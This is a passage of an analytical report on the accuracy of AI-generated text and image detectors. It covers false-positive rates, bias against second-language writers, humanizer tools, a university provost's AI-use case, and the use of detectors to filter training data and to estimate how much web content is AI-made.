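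The gap is wider for languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the open Pangram model caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text on RAID but only 36% of AI text in a benchmark of eight other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, German and Russian. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same non-English texts. More than half of the non-English web pages in the study were in languages missing from all the researchers' validation sets, and the benchmark had no French, Spanish or Japanese. False positives can also rise in other languages, as they did when a threshold set on English was applied to Spanish texts.

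### The dispute over non-native writers

The best-known claim about detector bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023). Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, as summarized in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026). The same detectors were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language.

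Do, who founded an education-technology company, gives the usual explanation that people writing carefully in a second language use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which makes their writing more predictable. The 2023 result is too large to be a fluke of a small sample. A measured rate of 61% on 91 essays has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the low end would be about half. A more serious question is whether the result applies to detectors now in use or to writing other than exam essays.

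*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found no sign of the gap. Before ChatGPT, international applicants and those who had taken an English proficiency exam (TOEFL or IELTS) were no more likely than others to have an essay wrongly flagged. The paper reports this in a footnote without separate rates, but its other figures limit how large a gap could be. In the three early cycles, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one of five essays for about 0.8% of all applicants. About 21% of applicants in the whole study submitted language scores. If the share was similar in the early cycles, the rate among test-takers would have been below 4% even if every wrongly flagged applicant had been a test-taker.

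A rate of 61% is therefore impossible in that setting, but the two studies do not contradict each other. They used detectors from three years apart, and several leading detectors now learn from large collections of human writing instead of relying mainly on predictability. The writers also differed. Applicants to a selective master's programme in English, with weeks to polish their essays, probably write more varied prose than people sitting a timed exam. The admissions study also counted only high-confidence "AI" labels. Running current detectors on new exam essays would show how much of the improvement comes from the detectors.

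The accuracy figures in *Who Writes What* could hide a severe bias against learners of English. The paper took 5,138 essays by Asian learners of English and native speakers, and had 12 language models write essays in the persona of each writer. Binoculars was more accurate on the learners' texts (93–95%) than on the native speakers' (90%), which seems to be the opposite of the 2023 bias. But these figures pool human and AI texts, with 12 AI essays for every human one, so a detector that wrongly flagged every learner's own essay would lose only about 8 points of accuracy. There were also only 73 native speakers.

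*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (Za'rour and Altakhaineh, 2026) examined academic papers by one second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. The researchers simulated a detector using five signs of predictable writing, such as formulaic phrases and a narrow vocabulary. One version flagged 62% of the manuscripts and a stricter one flagged 38%. This shows how conventional academic prose could trigger a detector based on predictability. The results don't establish how common such flags are, because the researchers chose an author whose work had already been flagged and, as they note, their simulation is not equivalent to a commercial detector.

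On this evidence, a university should not assume that current commercial detectors flag most non-native writers, or that the bias against them has disappeared. The admissions result covers one programme and two detectors, and the older kind of detector is still freely available.

### What a clean test can prove

A test with no false positives sounds conclusive, but how much it proves depends on its size. Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is f and a tester runs it on n human texts, each with the same independent chance of a false flag. The probability that the detector flags none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

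(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, (1 − f)ⁿ is close to e^(−fn). Taking logarithms gives f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the bound is about 3/n. Here is what it gives for some of the clean results above, and for a study of 160 genuine student assignments that Do cites as evidence that detectors can work:

| Test with no false positives | Human texts | True rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
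| Student assignments cited by Do | 160 | 1.9% |
| Pangram on résumés | 192 | 1.6% |
| Pangram and GPTZero on RAID texts | 200 | 1.5% |
| Pangram on novel excerpts | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Pangram on all six genres, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0.15% |

Each of these results is consistent with a true rate of zero, but none is enough to confirm a cap of 0.1%. Confirming a cap of 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean texts, fifteen times as many as Jabarian and Imas had. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if the detector makes one false flag and to about 6.3 if it makes two. Pangram 4's two flags in 20,100 web pages therefore put its true rate on such pages below about 0.03%.

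The formula assumes independent errors. When false positives cluster, as they did by website, a sample gives less information than its size suggests. A thousand pages from ten websites might produce no false positives because none of the ten templates happened to trigger the detector, so the sample would be closer to ten independent items than to a thousand. The same could apply to a thousand lab reports that follow one department's template.

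The bound also applies only to texts like those in the sample. More than half of the 1,992 passages were excerpts from novels published before 2000, and none were student essays. A university that takes 0.15% as the upper limit for its students is assuming, without evidence from the test, that their essays resemble the sample.

### Testing a detector on one's own text

An institution with an archive can run the same kind of test as the admissions researchers. It first decides which label, at what confidence and for texts of what length, will count as a flag. It then runs the detector on human writing of the same kind from before capable chatbots, such as essays from the same courses.

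The web study stopped at the end of 2021, while the admissions study included essays from late 2022. In the admissions study, every rule flagged more applicants in 2022 than in 2021, and the share flagged by Pangram's looser rule rose from 7.2% to 11.9%. The increase could be due to chance, a change in the applicants, or a little real AI use. Using text from 2021 or earlier avoids the question of AI use.

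The control text should go through the same steps as live submissions. If instructors will upload essays with cover pages, reference lists and assignment questions, the institution should either include these in the test files or remove them from both the test files and the live submissions. Reading the wrongly flagged texts also helps, because a cause such as a shared template or a quoted question is easy to spot and often easy to fix.

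An institution that adjusts the threshold needs one sample of essays to set it and a separate sample to measure the error rate. Using the same essays for both would give a best-case rate, as in the Jabarian and Imas test. With 6,000 old essays, the institution could set the threshold on half and check it on the other half. If the detector falsely flagged none of the second 3,000, that would support a 0.1% cap on false flags. One false flag among the 3,000 would not, but three among about 7,800 would. At the average prices that Jabarian and Imas paid in 2025, from 2.3 cents per passage for Pangram to 5.7 cents for GPTZero, scoring 6,000 texts would cost roughly $140 to $340.

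The institution should count false positives separately for groups that may face higher error rates. If only 300 of the essays are by second-language writers and none are flagged, the result shows only that the group's false-positive rate is below 1%, which is ten times the cap. The institution can collect more essays from that group, or accept that it does not know the rate and act on flags more cautiously. If it makes decisions about students rather than single texts, it should also count how many students would have received at least one flag over a year's work.

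Tests on old text can't establish a detector's error rate on current writing, because human prose may have changed since 2021 through new topics, new writing software or the influence of chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* allows its estimated error rates to shift after 2021, but the size of the shift depends partly on an assumption. An institution can check directly by running the detector on a modest sample of new text written under supervision. One benchmark in that study contains 95 essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. If a detector flagged none of them, that would only rule out false positive rates above about 3%, which is enough to detect a serious failure but not to confirm that the detector meets a strict limit.

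Control text also can't show how much AI writing a detector misses. To estimate the catch rate, the institution has to generate essays with current models, using its own assignments, and see how many the detector flags. It has to repeat this as students move to new models, and repeat the whole test when the vendor changes the detector. The admissions study used Pangram 3.1, and by October 2026 the web researchers were using Pangram 4. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, like the stress tests regulators run on banks, so that users can reset their thresholds before large-scale abuse emerges.

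## Is flagging AI-edited work an error?

Suppose a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to improve the prose without changing the argument, and a detector flags the result. The usual error rates do not settle whether this flag is a mistake, because calculating them requires classifying every item as either human-made or AI-made. AI-edited text, which a person drafts and a language model then rewords or corrects, is partly both.

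Whether flagging AI-edited work is an error depends on what the detector's user wants to know. Someone collecting human prose for a dataset wants to know whether a machine worded the text, so the flag is correct. An instructor wants to know whether the student broke the course's rules, so the same flag is wrong if the course permits AI editing. A review site wants to know whether a review misled its readers, and it probably didn't if a real customer ate the meal and had a chatbot tidy her account of it. A court may need to know whether a recording is authentic. A detector might flag a genuine phone call because someone used AI software to remove the background noise, even though the speakers did say those words.

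A correct "human" result can mislead in the same way. For example, a student may have bought the essay from a friend, or a skilled impressionist may have made the voice recording.

### How often detectors flag edited abstracts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, by Karr and colleagues, measures how often detectors flag AI-edited text. The researchers took 642 published research abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite made with the full article to consult, and a new abstract written from the article. The researchers then ran Pangram and GPTZero on the originals and the new versions at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share each detector flagged.

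| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| AI rewrote the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| AI rewrote it using the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| AI wrote a new one from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, so the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere up to about 1%. Both flagged more abstracts as the AI's part in them grew, but readers cannot tell from a single flag how large that part was.

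Flag rates on the recent originals, some of which may contain AI text, varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology ones. Greater use of AI since 2023 in fields such as political science and theology seems the more likely explanation. Karr and colleagues point out that long and academic words go with higher scores, which might suggest that the detectors penalise the style of the humanities. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology, which presumably also used long words.

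The study tested abstracts, which are short and formal, so student essays may score differently. The prompt also went beyond a grammar check, asking the model to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. A student who only had a chatbot fix commas would probably face a lower risk than the table implies.

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, took 400 Arabic articles published in 2020 or earlier and had ten language models polish them by 10%, 25%, 50% or 75%. OriginalityAI flagged 8% of the untouched articles and 88% of the versions that two of the models, Mistral and Gemma-3, had polished by 10%. The paper counts all of these flags as false positives because it considers the articles still their authors' work. A dataset builder who wanted only human wording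 might count many of them as correct.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could allow light AI help by setting a strict cap on false positives, since a tool like Grammarly would then be unlikely to trigger a flag. The results for the abstracts give some reason to doubt this. When Gemini rewrote the older abstracts on their own, the middle half of Pangram's scores ran from 0.143 to 1.000. At least a quarter of these edited abstracts therefore scored at or very near the maximum, and a school could avoid flagging them only by raising the threshold so high that it flagged almost nothing. The cap may still work for pure grammar correction, which Karr and colleagues did not test.

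### The same flags under different rules

The error rate depends heavily on whether such flags count as errors. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, of which 500 are unaided, 400 AI-edited and 100 AI-drafted. If Pangram flags them at the same rates as it flagged the 2013–2015 abstracts, with the abstract-only rewrites standing in for AI-edited essays, it flags about 258 edited essays and 97 drafted ones, 355 in all. The table shows how many of those 355 flags count as errors under three possible course rules.

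| Course rule | Essays that break it | Flags that are right | Rule-abiding essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 500 | 355 (100%) | 0% |
| AI may edit but not draft | 100 | 97 (27%) | 29% |
| Any AI use, if disclosed (half disclose) | 250 | 178 (50%) | 24% |

When the rule permits AI editing, the detector flags 29% of the students who followed it. That is almost 300 times the 0.1% ceiling calculated earlier for accusations at the same 10% base rate. A detector that was better at recognizing machine wording would have a higher error rate under this rule, because it would flag more of the edited essays.

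Karr and colleagues make the same point about their own figures. If a rewritten abstract counts as AI text, Pangram missed 35.6% of the older ones. If it counts as a human author's work that AI polished, the same scores mean that Pangram wrongly flagged 64.4% of them.

### Text that has been through a humanizer

A humanizer rewrites AI text so that detectors do not flag it. Karr and colleagues ran all the abstracts through one commercial humanizer and scored them again. At least 96% of the AI versions passed both detectors in both periods. Pangram had flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that Gemini rewrote alone, but it flagged 3.6% of them afterwards.

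A student who openly uses a chatbot to polish a draft may thus be much more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then hides it. The paper warns against treating the two rates as the false positives and false negatives of a single test, because edited text counts as human work in the first and as AI text in the second. The comparison between the two students still holds. Even if all the flagged items in the 2023–2025 group were of the kinds that relied on the article, more than 90% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch must have passed Pangram.

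This also lowers the false-positive rate that a university can accept. The 0.1% ceiling was based on a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays. If every student who had AI write an essay also used a humanizer this effective, the detector would catch about 3% of their essays, and the ceiling would fall to about 0.004%.

Jabarian and Imas got a very different result for Pangram. They ran all of their AI passages through another commercial humanizer, and Pangram missed 0–5% of them, depending on the genre and the model that wrote them. OriginalityAI missed 2–21% and GPTZero 26–77%.

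Length cannot explain much of the difference between the studies' results. The abstracts averaged about 180 words, while more than half of the Jabarian and Imas passages were novel excerpts of nearly 1,000 words, but Pangram also caught at least 95% of humanized Amazon reviews, which started out at around 80 words. The thresholds cannot explain the difference either. Jabarian and Imas's best thresholds for Pangram were very low for reviews, which would make humanized reviews easier to catch, but they were almost 1 for novels and résumés, and Pangram missed no humanized passages of either kind.

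The most likely cause is the humanizer. The two teams used different ones, and Karr and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram than the May 2025 version Jabarian and Imas tested, presumably against a newer humanizer. GPTZero also did worse in the later study, which fits a stronger humanizer better than a fault in one detector. Nobody can confirm this from the two papers, since neither team ran both humanizers on the same texts. A university should therefore treat a detector's resistance to humanizers as a result for one product at one time. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race.

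Neither study reports whether the humanized text was still good. In one of Jabarian and Imas's examples, a news story about a failed state bill, the humanized version blames "a recent court loss" that does not appear in the AI original. A student who submitted such text might escape the detector but lose marks for the content.

### What "mixed" labels do to the error rates

Vendors have responded to the editing problem with finer labels. According to Karr and colleagues, Pangram has advertised separate classes for fully human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted and fully AI-generated text since version 3.0. GPTZero's labels do not separate AI drafting from AI editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* explains that GPTZero's "AI" label includes human text that AI has rewritten, while "Mixed" means that a document contains both human and AI passages. An instructor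 therefore can't conclude from an "AI" label that the student did not write a draft.

Counting "Mixed" as a flag catches more partial AI use, but it raised Pangram's false-positive rate on the pre-ChatGPT essays from at most 0.1% to as much as 2.8%. In 2023, the first admissions cycle after ChatGPT's release, Pangram labelled 7.4% of essays "AI" and 27.5% either "AI" or "Mixed". If the 2022 false-positive rates still applied, about 1% of flags were wrong when only "AI" counted, and up to 10% when "Mixed" counted too.

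The programme had banned all generative AI from that cycle on, so an essay with a few AI paragraphs broke the ban. The strict label missed many such essays, which is an argument for the looser rule. But the flags it adds are only about 87% likely to be right, so acting on them makes sense only if a false positive is at most about six times as bad as a miss. That would be acceptable to a researcher estimating how many essays contain some AI text, who could subtract the expected false positives from the total, but not to an admissions office that rejected people because of a flag.

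Testing a detector on control text cannot show whether it labels edited essays correctly. An institution that wants to rely on these labels must therefore also test the detector on old essays that a current model has edited to a known degree.

### AI editing admitted, authorship claimed

In August 2026 *The Washington Post* published a column on AI cheating by Santiago Schnell, then provost of Dartmouth College. The news site Semafor ran the AI detector Pangram on guest columns in major newspapers, and *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reported that Pangram had identified Schnell's column as 100% AI-written. Schnell said he had written the essay from his "own thinking" and then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar.

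*Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026), in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, found that Pangram labeled a median of 96% of the text in Schnell's 2026 publications as AI-written. His writing from before ChatGPT's release was classified as human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). Those older works serve as a control for this one author and make it unlikely that Pangram was reacting to his usual style.

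He did not deny using AI. He told the newspaper that he used it for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization". *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026) reports him saying that it did not "substitute" for his "research, intellectual judgment or authorship". A score of 96% could not settle that claim. Many of the abstracts that Gemini only rewrote got the highest possible score, so 96% is consistent with both a human draft that a chatbot reworded throughout and a text that it wrote from the start. The same problem arose that month at Berkeley, where Pangram flagged an op-ed by the mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova, according to The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*. She says that AI only edited the op-ed and that she put 80 hours of her own work into it.

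A committee appointed by Dartmouth's president judged the provost's conduct by the rules of the publications he wrote for. It used no detector, according to Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026). The committee concentrated on works whose publisher barred AI or required disclosure, where the disclosure was missing or incomplete and records of his AI use existed. For a paper on chemical kinetics, logs from his Dartmouth account with the chatbot Claude showed that he had used it to substantially edit the manuscript, fix code and generate figures. He had argued that the journal required disclosure only when AI was used to develop a paper, make substantive edits or translate, and that he had used it for none of these. The committee disagreed after reading his prompts to Claude.

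The committee concluded that he had broken disclosure rules in at least two cases, the kinetics paper and the *Post* column, and that he had not been forthcoming about his AI use. He resigned on 28 October, according to Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026). If both publishers had allowed undisclosed AI editing, Pangram's scores would have been the same, but there would have been no disclosure rule to break. The committee did not review all of his 30 or more recent publications, and he did not hand over the logs from his personal chatbot accounts, so its findings do not show whether his other publications complied with their publishers' rules.

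## How much error can bulk filtering and measurement tolerate?

Developers use detectors to remove AI content from training data, and researchers use them to estimate how much of a large collection is AI-made. Both uses can tolerate more error than a university or a court can, because no one is accused of anything. Estimation can tolerate even higher error rates than filtering, provided the researcher knows what those rates are.

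### What one wrong removal costs

Developers filter mainly to prevent model collapse, in which generative models become worse or less varied because they train on earlier models' output. A model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so its output is less varied than the text it learned from, and a second model trained on that output has less variety to learn from. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a feedback loop that gradually erases rare examples. The web is the main source of training text, and *SynthSentry* (2026) assumes that any large crawl contains an unknown amount of AI text.

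Wrongly dropping one human page does very little harm, because the page stays online and its author loses nothing. The dataset also has plenty of others, since an average Common Crawl scan in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to score. Developers already throw away human work for many other reasons. For its image generator, the Chinese technology company Tencent began with over 10 billion images and kept less than 45% after removing blurred, duplicate, watermarked and otherwise unsuitable ones, according to its *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). It was therefore reasonable to treat the two errors as equally harmful when calculating the 28% ceiling for filtering.

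Scale also pushes developers towards less accurate detectors. At the 2.3 cents per passage that Jabarian and Imas paid for Pangram in 2025, scoring one scan would cost about $37 million before any discount. The open Pangram model is free, but it scored about 30 pages a second in the web study, so a single copy would need about 20 months to score one scan.

Wrongly removing human text may do more harm when a developer has more compute, because each extra page is then more useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that filtering web text for quality matters less as training compute grows. It projects that raw Common Crawl text would eventually work better than every filtered version tested, though this could take up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The data in that study predates 2023 and probably contains little AI text, so the result does not show that AI text is harmless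 in large models.

### When the errors fall on one group

Wrongly removing pages does little harm only if the errors are spread across many kinds of pages. If a detector keeps flagging the same language, dialect or type of site, the filter systematically removes that material, leaving few similar pages to replace it. The open Pangram model, for example, had a false-positive rate of 4.5% on English-only control pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones.

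The next table applies those rates to 1,000 pages of each kind, using Visokay and colleagues' estimates of how many such pages contained AI text in August 2026. It assumes that the model catches 72% of the AI text in both groups, as it does on English benchmark text.

| | English-only | Bilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with AI text | 328 | 202 |
| AI pages removed | 236 | 145 |
| Human pages removed | 30 | 227 |
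| Share of removals that are right | 89% | 39% |
| FPR ceiling if both errors cost the same | 35% | 18% |

On English-only pages, the filter would be worth using even if losing a human-written page were almost eight times as bad as keeping an AI-generated one. On bilingual pages, it removes more human text than AI text. If a developer combined the two groups in their actual proportions, 64% of removals would be correct, and the developer might conclude that the filter was good enough for both.

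The open model has the opposite weakness outside English, where it caught only 36% of AI text, so a filter built on it would leave most of that text in the dataset. Jarvis and colleagues use the term "curation bias" for this kind of outcome, in which a filter removes authentic but unusual language and leaves synthetic text in place.

They also point out that communities with little text online find it expensive to collect more, so for them losing a human page is worse than keeping an AI page. About 17% of non-English-only pages contained AI text. At that rate, a filter that catches 36% of the AI pages can wrongly remove up to about 7% of human pages before it does more harm than good, if the two errors are equally bad. If losing a human page is ten times as bad, the limit is 0.7%, which is lower than the 1% at which many researchers set their detectors.

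Detectors may also mistake repetitive legal, clinical and source-code text for machine output, so *SynthSentry* plans a separate false-positive analysis for them. A developer can measure the false-positive rate for any group of pages by running the detector on pages in that group from before 2022. If the rate exceeds the group's ceiling, the developer can raise the threshold for that group or leave its pages unfiltered.

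### How image developers filter

Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image generator that the Chinese delivery company trained on 1.2 billion images. Its developers found that even a small fraction of AI images in the training data gave its output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The AI images made the model settle early on a narrow style, which sped up the first stages of training but limited how realistic the model could later become. The team built its own detector to remove AI images, aiming to exclude them all from the first two training stages. In the next stage, the only synthetic images it allowed were ones that people had picked by hand.

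This policy treats missing an AI image as a worse error than removing a real photograph. Removing nearly all AI images requires a low detection threshold, which also removes many real photographs. Meituan was willing to lose human work for other reasons too. It limited illustrations, cartoons and other art to about 0.5% of the images in the first stage, because too much art made the model worse at realism.

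In the final stage of training, Meituan rewarded the generator for images that an AI-image detector classified as real. If other developers do the same, future AI images will be harder to filter out.

Tencent used an AI-image detector and also removed every image, including human-made ones, from any source with a high proportion of AI content. Suppose that AI made 80 of a source's 100 images, and that the detector catches 90% of AI images and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. After the detector has run, about 8 AI images and 20 human ones remain. Removing them all makes sense only if keeping an AI image is at least 2.5 times as bad as losing a human one. If the detector caught only half of the AI images, 40 would remain, and dropping the source would be reasonable even if losing a human image were twice as bad as keeping an AI one. So Tencent either considers missed AI images much more harmful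 than lost human ones or does not trust its detector to find them.

The third example, from Alibaba, is more cautious. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a detector that removes only images it confidently identifies as AI-made. This high threshold suggests that the Alibaba team gives more weight to false positives than Meituan or Tencent does. The team also kept some flawed photographs and described the flaws in the captions so that the model would learn to recognise them, which fits this reading.

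None of the three accounts of filtering gives the detector's error rates, and Wang and colleagues do not say what score counts as high confidence, so outsiders cannot check the filters. If 8 billion of Tencent's 10 billion images were human-made, a 5% false-positive rate would have removed 400 million of them, and readers of the report could not tell.

### Text filters and wanted AI text

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists the ways language model developers respond to the risk of collapse: data cleaning, watermarking, policies on synthetic data and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance". The list does not include how many human documents a developer is prepared to lose.

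Ordinary quality filters remove some machine-made text without trying to detect its origin. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. In a reproduction of the filters behind FineWeb, a large public training dataset, 3% of the archived maze pages got through. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents found one maze page, which discusses things "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 443 million does no harm, but fluent text from a modern chatbot would presumably pass such filters much more easily than this gibberish.

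Developers also want some AI text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), language models rewrite web pages into tutorials and other structured formats for training, and one configuration produced 10.5 million documents. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier research found that adding AI text carelessly can cause collapse, while selecting it carefully can reduce the risk or even improve the model. Developers can exempt synthetic text they made themselves from the filter. But nobody can be sure whether a person or an AI wrote a particular page on the open web, so filtering those pages may also remove useful AI text.

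### Weighting documents by their scores

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a method that needs no cut-off. They fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million), on Wikipedia passages. Each model then read the first half of every passage and wrote a new second half, and the results became training data for the next generation. They continued for nine generations after the first.

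GPT-2 got much worse at predicting real Wikipedia text when each generation of the model trained only on the previous generation's output. With the usual random sampling methods, its perplexity (lower is better) rose from about 29 to between 45 and 59, and SmolLM2's rose from about 13 to between 15 and 24.

The researchers then mixed human passages into the training data and hid which were which. A detector with 150 million parameters, small enough to run on a large dataset, gave each passage i a score qᵢ for how likely it was to be AI-written. Instead of deleting high scorers, the researchers drew passages at random, with each passage's chance of selection on a draw equal to:

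wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ᵐ / Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ)ᵐ

The denominator sums over all the passages, so the weights add up to 1. The exponent is m = 1 + t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold at which the detector worked best. Here t was 0.8674, so m is about 7.5. The researchers drew 1.5 times as many passages as the pool contained, allowing each passage to be repeated up to ten times.

Such a large exponent makes the weights fall steeply:

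| Detector score | Weight relative to a score of 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% |

At the detector's own threshold of 0.87, a passage that scores 0.7 counts as human, but this method selects it about 4,000 times less often than one that scores 0.1. The method therefore behaves much like a strict filter with a low threshold, and would give little protection to a group of writers whose work tends to score in the middle of the range.

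The weighting helped in all twelve combinations of model, word-choice method and data mix. By the last generation, perplexity was between 1.5% and 7.4% lower than without it in eleven of them and 25.7% lower in the twelfth. In one typical case, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.2 to 31.3 without weighting, but only to about 29.5 with it. These gains came from a fairly inaccurate detector, which classified 95% of texts correctly on familiar material but only 86% on new subjects and text from a model it had not seen.

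When the pool held equal numbers of human and synthetic passages, weighting also did better than a perfect filter that removed every synthetic passage and nothing else. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text is useful in training. If so, some of the synthetic text a detector misses does no harm, and even a perfect filter could remove too much.

Their comparison does not fully establish this. For every 100 human passages, the pool also contained 100 synthetic ones, so the weighted method drew 300 passages, while a perfect filter would leave 100. As the paper describes the set-up, the weighted models may have benefited from seeing each human passage about three times. Giving the perfect filter the same number of draws would separate the effect of weighting from the effect of repetition. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains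 further on a small dataset, and only English Wikipedia, so the results might not hold for a large model trained from scratch on the web.

### How serious is model collapse?

The case for accepting many false positives depends on how much damage the missed AI text does, and researchers disagree about that. Jarvis and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which, at sufficient scale, about 1% synthetic data changes how much a model gains from additional data. In one simplified mathematical model they describe, cutting the error tenfold normally takes ten times as much data, but a hundred times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic. They acknowledge that this model may be too pessimistic.

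Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Position*, argue that the threat of model collapse is overstated. They found eight definitions of the term, some conflicting, in 28 earlier papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another took it as evidence that collapse was avoidable because the error had stopped rising.

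Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that the most alarming results come from experiments that delete all the real data after each generation, as Drayson and colleagues did in their first experiment. Developers keep their old data, add to it and improve how they select it. This argument is more persuasive about catastrophic collapse, since no developer has a reason to discard all its human text. It is weaker against the concern about 1% synthetic data, which does not depend on deleting the real data.

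Both sides agree that losing rare material is a real danger. A developer who filters with a detector that flags unusual human writing could cause this loss while trying to prevent it, because the filter removes the same rare material that model collapse would erase.

The disagreement affects the ratio of the harm done by an AI page to the harm of losing a human one. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right and that ratio is only a tenth, the 28% ceiling for filtering falls to 2.8%. If AI pages are much more harmful than lost human ones, the formula allows any false-positive rate. That result is misleading because the formula assumes every lost page does the same harm, but each further loss does more harm when a developer has already discarded most of a dataset.

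### Estimating how much is AI-made

A researcher who wants to know what share of a collection is AI-made does not need to identify the AI items. Flags come from two sources, the AI items that the detector catches and the human items that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = true share × catch rate + (1 − true share) × FPR

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (catch rate − FPR)

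Suppose a detector has the open Pangram model's false-positive rate of 4.5% and catch rate of 72%, and it flags 27% of a collection of English web pages. The true share of AI pages is (27 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or 33%. The raw figure is too low because the missed AI pages outnumber the wrongly flagged human ones. With these error rates, the two errors cancel out when about 14% of the pages are AI-made, and below that share the raw figure is too high.

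The correction works even for detectors with poor error rates, as long as they flag AI items at a higher rate than human ones. But as the gap between the catch rate and the false-positive rate shrinks, small errors in estimating either rate have larger effects on the result. When the two rates are equal, the flagged share contains no information about the true share. Binoculars came close to this in the web study. It caught 73% of AI text on a benchmark, but the researchers' model estimated that its catch rate on real web pages was almost the same as its false-positive rate.

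The catch rate is usually the hardest input to measure. Researchers can measure the false-positive rate on old pages, but nobody has a representative sample of today's AI pages with reliable labels. The open Pangram model's catch rate ranged from 66% to 100% on English benchmarks it had not trained on. With 27% of pages flagged, the estimated share of AI pages would be 37% at the lowest catch rate and 24% at the highest.

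Trends are easier to estimate than levels. If the error rates stay constant, the change in the true share equals the change in the flagged share divided by (catch rate − false positive rate), which removes most of the uncertainty about false positives. But the rates may change. For example, web pages became longer over the study period, and detectors work better on long texts, so some of the increase in flags may come from better detection.

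Visokay and colleagues apply a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans. They use a statistical model to estimate separate false-positive rates by language, page length, type of site and how central the site is in the web's link network. They also reweight the results to match the whole archive, because the sample deliberately includes extra pages from the most central sites.

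By one estimate, about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and anything behind a login, so it excludes most social media.

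The true uncertainty is probably wider than that interval. The model can separate a change in the catch rate after 2021 from a change in the amount of AI text only by assuming that the catch rate did not change much. It also assumes that the two detectors miss AI pages independently, but on benchmarks they tended to miss the same ones, which the researchers note makes their estimate too low. The sharp rise since 2022 is much better established than the exact figure.

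Some studies skip the correction. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025, and it labelled 9.1% of them "AI" or "Mixed". They relied on Pangram's low reported false-positive rates, 0.001% on news in the company's own tests and 0.08% in the Jabarian and Imas test. Two of the co-authors, Emi and Spero, built the detector. Counting "Mixed" labels raised Pangram's false-positive rate considerably on the admissions essays.

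In the study's own data, Pangram flagged only 0.7% of news articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, so its false-positive rate on those articles cannot be much above 0.7%. If that rate applied to all newspapers and Pangram caught every AI-written article, the corrected AI share across all newspapers would be about 8.5%. The correction therefore changes the reported share little, unless Pangram wrongly flags human-written articles far more often in local papers than in national ones. For the three national papers, however, false positives at that rate could account for all the flags.

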